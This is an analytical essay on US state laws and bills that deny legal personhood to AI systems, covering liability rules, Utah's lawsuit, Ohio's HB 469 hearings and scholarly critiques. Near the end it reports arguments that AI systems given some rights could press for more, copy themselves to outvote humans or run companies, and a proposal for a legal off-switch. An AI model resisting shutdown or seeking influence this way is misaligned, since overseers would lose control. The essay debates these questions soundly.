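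Defenders of the bans argued partly from property rights. Miller counted the right to own and control "animals, natural resources and technology" among the most fundamental rights, and warned that lawsuits on behalf of animals threatened that right. His example was better than those Nichols gave. In 2021 a federal magistrate judge in Cincinnati had recognised the offspring of Pablo Escobar's hippos as "interested persons". The argument also applies to AI, since a machine that nobody could own would be worth little to the company that built it. But in both states AI was already property, and nobody was asking a court to change that.

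Other supporters argued that humans are unique. Karen Andrews, a constituent of Brooks, told Utah's senators that extending the word "person" to lakes and rodents would change "what humanity is". Another witness described human beings as stewards of nature, not its equals. Liebman replies that advocates for animals and nature do not ask for the same rights as humans. For example, they want a chicken to be able to stretch its wings, not to worship freely. He accepts that "person" could mean "human being", but he thinks this definition only lists who is in the category without explaining why.

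The same idea of human uniqueness helps answer another charge of inconsistency. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, points out that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. She argues that if embryos count because of what they may become, so should AI, which may come to share human characteristics. This argument works against someone who relies on an embryo's potential, but not against a legislator who thinks an embryo is already a human being, as Utah's code describes an unborn child.

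Senator Kennedy replied that Utah's legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without giving it "rights to be a person". Under the bundle theory, a thing can have a few legal rights without being a person, which supports his view. Utah's definition supports it less, because if personhood means "legal rights and obligations", a right for the lake looks like part of personhood. The legislature could avoid this problem by passing a new statute, but a court or a city council could not.

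### The lawsuit against Utah's ban

The Nonhuman Rights Project and a Salt Lake City lawyer, Joel Ban, sued Utah on 29 January 2025. The group's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asked a state court to strike the law down under four clauses of Utah's constitution. Two claims were that the legislature had taken over the courts' power to develop the common law and to decide cases. The third was that it had tried to bind future legislatures for ever. The fourth was that nobody can enforce a trust in a pet's favour if the pet can no longer be a legal person. The complaint barely mentioned AI, apart from quoting the statute's list and remarking once that artificial general intelligence might be only decades away.

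Utah replied that the law "merely codifies" the existing rule that personhood belongs to human beings and to entities the law already recognises. In its *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025), the Office of the Utah Attorney General also pointed out that any later legislature could repeal the law. This defeats the claim that the law binds future legislatures, and it means that the ban restrains the legislature very little. The state also cited Utah precedent that legislators may override judge-made common law. It defended its power to stop an ant from marrying an aardvark, and asked where the group would draw the line between dolphins, dogs, squirrels and ants.

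But the state's main argument was that the plaintiffs had no right to bring the case because neither had personally suffered an injury. They relied on a Utah doctrine that let suitable parties sue over matters of great public importance, and the legislature had just abolished that doctrine, effective 7 May 2025. The state suggested that someone with an actual pet trust would be a better plaintiff.

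On 8 May the court dismissed the suit as not fit for judicial decision, without ruling on whether the ban is constitutional. No appeal is known. Some later writing still treats the case as pending, possibly because a post on the group's website, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* (Davis, 2025), describes it as "working its way through Utah's courts".

A forum post, *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences*, called the suit the first substantial American court battle over personhood for AI models. Its author worried that the ban could stop an autonomous system from forming a company, filing a lawsuit or having a lawyer. A pet owner could still challenge the law if a court refused to enforce the owner's trust. Personal harm from the AI provision seems harder to show, since an AI system cannot sue and its owner loses nothing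 by the ban.

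## Ohio's bill and Tennessee's law: measures aimed at AI alone

Legislators in Ohio and Tennessee wrote bills about AI alone, whereas those in Idaho and Utah added AI to bills about rivers and animals and hardly discussed it. Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AI systems personhood and determine who pays for the harm they cause. Tennessee's Senate Bill 837, which changed the definition of one word, is the only one of the two to have become law.

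### What Ohio's bill would do

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in Ohio's House of Representatives, introduced *H. B. No. 469* on 23 September 2025. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would also bar them from becoming legal persons or being "considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

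The ban on personhood would be just as strong without the declaration, since companies are legal persons even though nobody thinks they are sentient. The declaration would matter mainly if a court or agency wanted to protect an AI system from suffering, as cruelty laws protect animals.

The bill then removes particular incidents of personhood:

- **Marriage.** An AI system cannot be the spouse or domestic partner of a human being or of another AI system. Any such marriage is void.
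- **Company office.** An AI system cannot be an officer, director or manager of a company, or hold a "similar role". Any such appointment is void.
- **Property.** An AI system cannot own, control or hold title to land, intellectual property, financial accounts or digital assets.
- **Liability.** An AI system cannot be liable for anything, and any attempt to make it liable is void.

This is clearer than Utah's ban, because a judge can see which incidents the legislature had in mind. But the property clause gives whatever an AI system earns or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", and these may be different people. If a bank in Columbus makes $1 million with a trading program licensed from a Californian developer, the clause doesn't settle which of them gets the money. Their contract would probably have to.

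Responsibility for harm falls on the owner or user "who directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions, but not for mere misuse by others. Owners must supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and either they or the developers must report deaths, serious injuries and major property damage to the authorities. Calling a system "aligned" (AI developers' term for one that pursues the goals its makers intended), "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not by itself excuse anyone.

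The last major provision of HB 469 would limit when a victim can collect from a parent company. A parent ordinarily does not owe its subsidiary's debts, but a court can make it pay in cases of abuse, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Under the bill, a victim would have to prove one of three things: that someone deliberately left the subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself. If a subsidiary had $20,000 and its AI system caused a $500,000 loss, the victim could not recover the remaining $480,000 from the parent without proving one of the three, which could be difficult without the parent's internal documents.

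### The breadth of "AI" and "owner"

HB 469 defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", such as problem solving, and produce outputs using data-driven algorithms, rules or other computation. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, told legislators that the definition covers spellcheckers and GPS navigation (Evans, 2025, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*). TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, made the same complaint.

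Ohio's bill defines AI broadly enough to include spellcheckers and navigation software. That breadth is harmless in the provisions denying AI personhood, such as the ban on marriage, but it matters much more for the duties the bill imposes. A courier firm would have to supervise its drivers' navigation software as an AI system that could affect public safety, and report a serious crash that involved it.

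The bill defines an "owner" as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. This includes developers, so they might be responsible as owners for other people's misuse, even though they would escape liability for it as developers. Signal Akron reported that the bill made developers legally responsible for harm, but Claggett, its sponsor, told Evans that "we're not gonna blame" companies when somebody misuses software that works correctly.

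A judge could reconcile the two rules by reading "who directed or employed the AI" as a limit on owners as well as users. A programmer who published a model but never ran it would not be responsible. A company that both builds a chatbot and runs it for the public would still be responsible as the operator. The legislature could make this plain by deleting the word "creates". The bill is loosely drafted elsewhere too. It defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that the makers did not program or expect, but never uses the term, as Strohacker (2025) pointed out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office.

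### Claggett's reasons and the hearings

Claggett gave two reasons for the bill, accountability and religion. He wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also argued that human beings are made "imago dei", in the image of God, and that no machine can be, however well it imitates them: "It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak". When the late-night host Stephen Colbert mocked the marriage ban, Claggett answered with a news story about a Japanese woman who had just married her AI boyfriend.

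The House Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs according to Fox News, held three hearings on the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists the witnesses. Claggett spoke on 21 October. On 4 November, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, and John Crisp of the company Falcon Forge AI supported the bill. On 13 November, TechNet opposed it, calling its liability rules "an existential risk" for developers, while Scott praised its aim and asked for changes.

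TechNet argued that product liability law already covers defective AI. Scott disagreed, because that law generally applies to tangible goods, not software. If he is right, extending it to software would be a much bigger change than the personhood ban. He accepted that the extension would be a "significant burden" for software companies and asked for an exemption for open-source developers, who give their code away. He also wanted the bill to deny "consciousness" instead of "sentience", since animals are sentient too.

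Claggett promised amendments, starting with the definition of AI, but the committee has not held another hearing or voted on the bill. Eight AI bills were pending in the committee in November 2026, and *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) reported that major AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. HB 469 is still pending in December 2026, but it will lapse when the two-year session ends unless both chambers pass it in the next few weeks.

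### Tennessee's single exclusion

Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody, both Republicans, filed Tennessee's bill in February 2025. Reneau pointed to companies with AI chief executives, chatbots on election ballots, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. Pody wanted to distinguish man-made systems from "God-created life", according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*.

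The first version would have added definitions to the rules for reading Tennessee's statutes. In the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025), "person" included companies and associations but not AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine". According to LegiPlex, a site that publishes bill texts, the bill also defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", which it described as a living member of *Homo sapiens*.

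Only the exclusion from "person" survived. The Senate passed the bill 26–6 on 6 April 2026, and the House passed it 93–2 two days later. It became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

Dropping the other definitions probably made the law safer, because a statutory definition of "life" could have affected abortion, medicine and insurance, which have little to do with software. The remaining exclusion works like North Dakota's. If a Tennessee statute lets "a person" apply for a licence, an AI system cannot apply. If a statute forbids "a person" to commit fraud, an AI system cannot break it, but someone who uses the system to commit fraud can. The legislature could still create a special status for AI in another statute.

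### The other states

By December 2026 four states had laws that exclude AI from personhood in some way. Bills in several others had failed or stalled.

| State | Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Ban covering AI, animals and nature | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Definition of "person" | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Ban covering AI, animals and nature | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | Definition of "person" | Enacted April 2026 |
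| Oklahoma | HB 3546, on AI alone | Passed the House 94–2; apparently dead |
| Missouri | SB 1012, on AI alone | Reached a House committee; apparently dead |
| Missouri | HB 1746, on AI alone | Cleared committee only; apparently dead |
| South Carolina and Washington | Bills with Utah's list | No passage known; apparently dead |
| Ohio | HB 469, on AI alone | Pending in committee |
| Kentucky | Proposal on AI alone | Announced September 2026 |

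The bills marked as apparently dead were in legislatures that have finished their 2026 sessions, so sponsors would have to introduce them again. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard compared AI to a tool that "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Eger's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order* (2026) reported that most of the state's AI bills had stalled by June.

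Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed Kentucky's bill, whereas most Democrats in Idaho and Utah opposed their states' bans. Her bill would also prevent anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

Missouri's House bill, the *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, resembles Ohio's but includes some of the changes that Ohio's witnesses wanted. It borrows the federal definition of AI and excludes people who release free open-source systems from its definition of "developer". It also spares companies punitive damages and criminal blame for negligence if they follow recognised standards for managing AI risk. But one clause provides "nor shall wrongdoing by the developer impute liability to the developer", which, read literally, would excuse developers from their own misconduct.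 The drafters presumably meant "deployer" in one of the two places.

### The White House and Missouri

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state-by-state regulation of AI. The order did not mention personhood, but it affected the debate in Missouri over a bill from state senator Joe Nicola, a Republican. The bill would bar personhood for AI, make owners and operators responsible for harm, and ban harmful deepfake videos. When Nicola brought it to the Senate floor, two fellow Republicans held it up. They feared that the federal government would withhold almost $90 million in broadband money from the state, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

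Nicola then telephoned Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs. By Nicola's account, Meyer called the bill overly broad and some of its penalties "a bit steep", and worried that it would hold back developers. Nicola began an eleventh draft and offered to soften the provisions on developers, but not those on deepfakes. A week later, a promised call with the White House's AI policy staff had not taken place.

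Like TechNet in Ohio, Meyer objected to regulating developers, and nothing in this account suggests that he minded the ban on personhood. The White House also intervened in Tennessee that week, but over Senator Ken Yager's separate bill on chatbot safety, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tennessee's personhood bill had no liability rules to object to, which may help explain why it passed so easily.

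### An AI director with a digital wallet

Suppose a company appoints an AI system to its board and gives it a digital wallet, software that holds the keys to cryptocurrency. The system sends a customer's $50,000 deposit to the wrong address, and nobody can recover it.

| Text | The appointment | The wallet | Who pays the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Not mentioned, but the AI cannot receive personhood | AI may operate it but not own it | Not mentioned; ordinarily the company |
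| Utah | Not mentioned, but no court or agency may treat the AI as a legal person | AI may operate it but not own it | Not mentioned; ordinarily the company |
| Tennessee | The AI cannot fill a post that a statute reserves for a "person" | The AI is not a "person" under any statute on ownership | Not mentioned; ordinarily the company |
| Ohio's bill | Void | AI cannot own or control it in law; the money belongs to whoever is responsible for the AI | The company that employed the AI; perhaps the developer, if a defect caused the loss |

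In all four states, the customer's claim is against the company. In Idaho, Utah and Tennessee, her claim rests on ordinary contract and negligence law, while Ohio's bill would put that rule in statute. None of the four texts guarantees that she will be paid if the company is insolvent.

Appointing an AI as a corporate director would usually fail even without a personhood law, because American company statutes generally require directors to be human. Ohio's bill would make the most difference to other kinds of business, which have looser rules on who can be a manager. It could also cause trouble for outsiders such as lenders. If a board approved a loan by three votes to two, with the AI in the majority, striking out its vote would leave a tie, and the lender might have to argue about whether the company had agreed to borrow.

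The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* warns that Ohio's rule on digital assets could halt experiments with smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when set conditions are met. That probably overstates the danger, because the clause denies that an AI system is a "legal entity" capable of controlling assets but does not forbid a company to let software operate its wallet. Even so, the legislature would do better to leave out "controlling", since software plainly can control assets.

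### Does a ban close the question permanently?

Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects that the states are settling a scientific question by statute. "Every such law closes the question of AI personhood permanently," he wrote in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026). None of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

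"Permanently" is legally wrong, because any later legislature can repeal these statutes by an ordinary vote, as Utah's attorney general pointed out when defending that state's ban. But Rost has identified how the lack of an expiry date changes the default. Opponents need a majority to repeal the law, instead of supporters needing one to keep it. That can matter because legislatures often leave old statutes alone.

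He suggests that Oklahoma could have let its ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Or a finding by a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, could trigger a compulsory review. Either option would keep the rule on liability in force for now, so the sponsors would lose little by agreeing.

Rost's complaint about science fits Ohio and Missouri, whose bills declare AI nonsentient, but it fits the enacted laws much less well. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee take no position on consciousness, and a legislature can refuse personhood to a conscious being, as all of them do with dogs. Rost also fears that oversight bodies will treat the matter as settled. He cites as precedent a 1996 restriction on federal money for promoting gun control, after which funding for gun violence research fell by 96 per cent. But Congress was threatening researchers'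 budgets then, and as Rost concedes, the AI bills do not restrict research funding.

Alexander and Simon (2025) also called HB 469 overbroad in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, although they agreed with Claggett that a talking donkey would not be human.

### The case for refusal

Most sponsors base their case on liability. Maynard told SAN that Oklahoma had to act early so that companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". Steinhauser told Ohio's legislators that HB 469 would close a loophole that could let a corporation deploy an AI agent and then disclaim responsibility for what it did. He also defended the marriage ban, saying that a spouse can make medical and financial decisions for someone who cannot.

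The loophole is mostly hypothetical, because the law already treats an AI system's acts as those of people or companies. Companies have tried other defences. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes two lawsuits by parents whose teenage children died by suicide after using chatbots. In one, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive, and that it offered a service, not a product. A federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument in May 2025. In the other, OpenAI also invoked free speech, and said that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had got around its safeguards.

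Neither company needed its chatbot to be a person to argue this, so Tennessee's definition would not have stopped them. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that personhood for software would create serious liability problems, but that states would help more by settling whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre make a broader argument in *The Rights Monster* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. Hoel and Aguirre consider two routes to personhood. An AI system might deserve rights for its own sake, as human beings do, or it might receive them for convenience, as companies do.

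They reject the first route because it requires a single, lasting subject whose experiences feel good or bad. They think the architecture of today's neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. In their view, even a conscious system would not qualify unless its experiences belonged to one lasting self, and frontier systems increasingly work as swarms.

They fear that the second route is a slippery slope. Rights are partly freedom from other people's control, and an AI system with a few rights could use them to press for more. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) gives the example of voting, where AI systems would soon outnumber humans because they can copy themselves.

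The voting example is weaker than it seems, because companies have been legal persons for centuries without voting in elections, and a legislature could let an AI system hold a bank account and still deny it a ballot. Hoel replies that people readily see AI systems as human and that the systems, unlike companies, can argue for themselves. That is a reasonable prediction about politics, though no government has yet granted an AI system the first right that is supposed to lead to the others.

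Alexander and Simon answer the point about control in a second paper, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026). They argue that even if some future AI systems became natural persons with a right to go on existing, American law would allow a compulsory off-switch, because courts balance rights against each other. The authorities could suspend a dangerous system and store its state, subject to regular review, though deleting it permanently might be harder to justify. This is a good answer about shutting systems down, but it doesn't address what an AI system might do with money or political influence while running.

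Hoel and Aguirre's more immediate worry is companies run entirely by AI, which they report Delaware is exploring. An AI system running such a company would exercise all the usual corporate rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems, and that owners register the systems and make the systems' decisions readable in court.

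The four enacted laws do little about this because none of them limits who may run a company. Ohio's bill would void an AI system's appointment to run one. But American courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its management, so a Delaware company run by AI could probably do business in Ohio without changing its manager.
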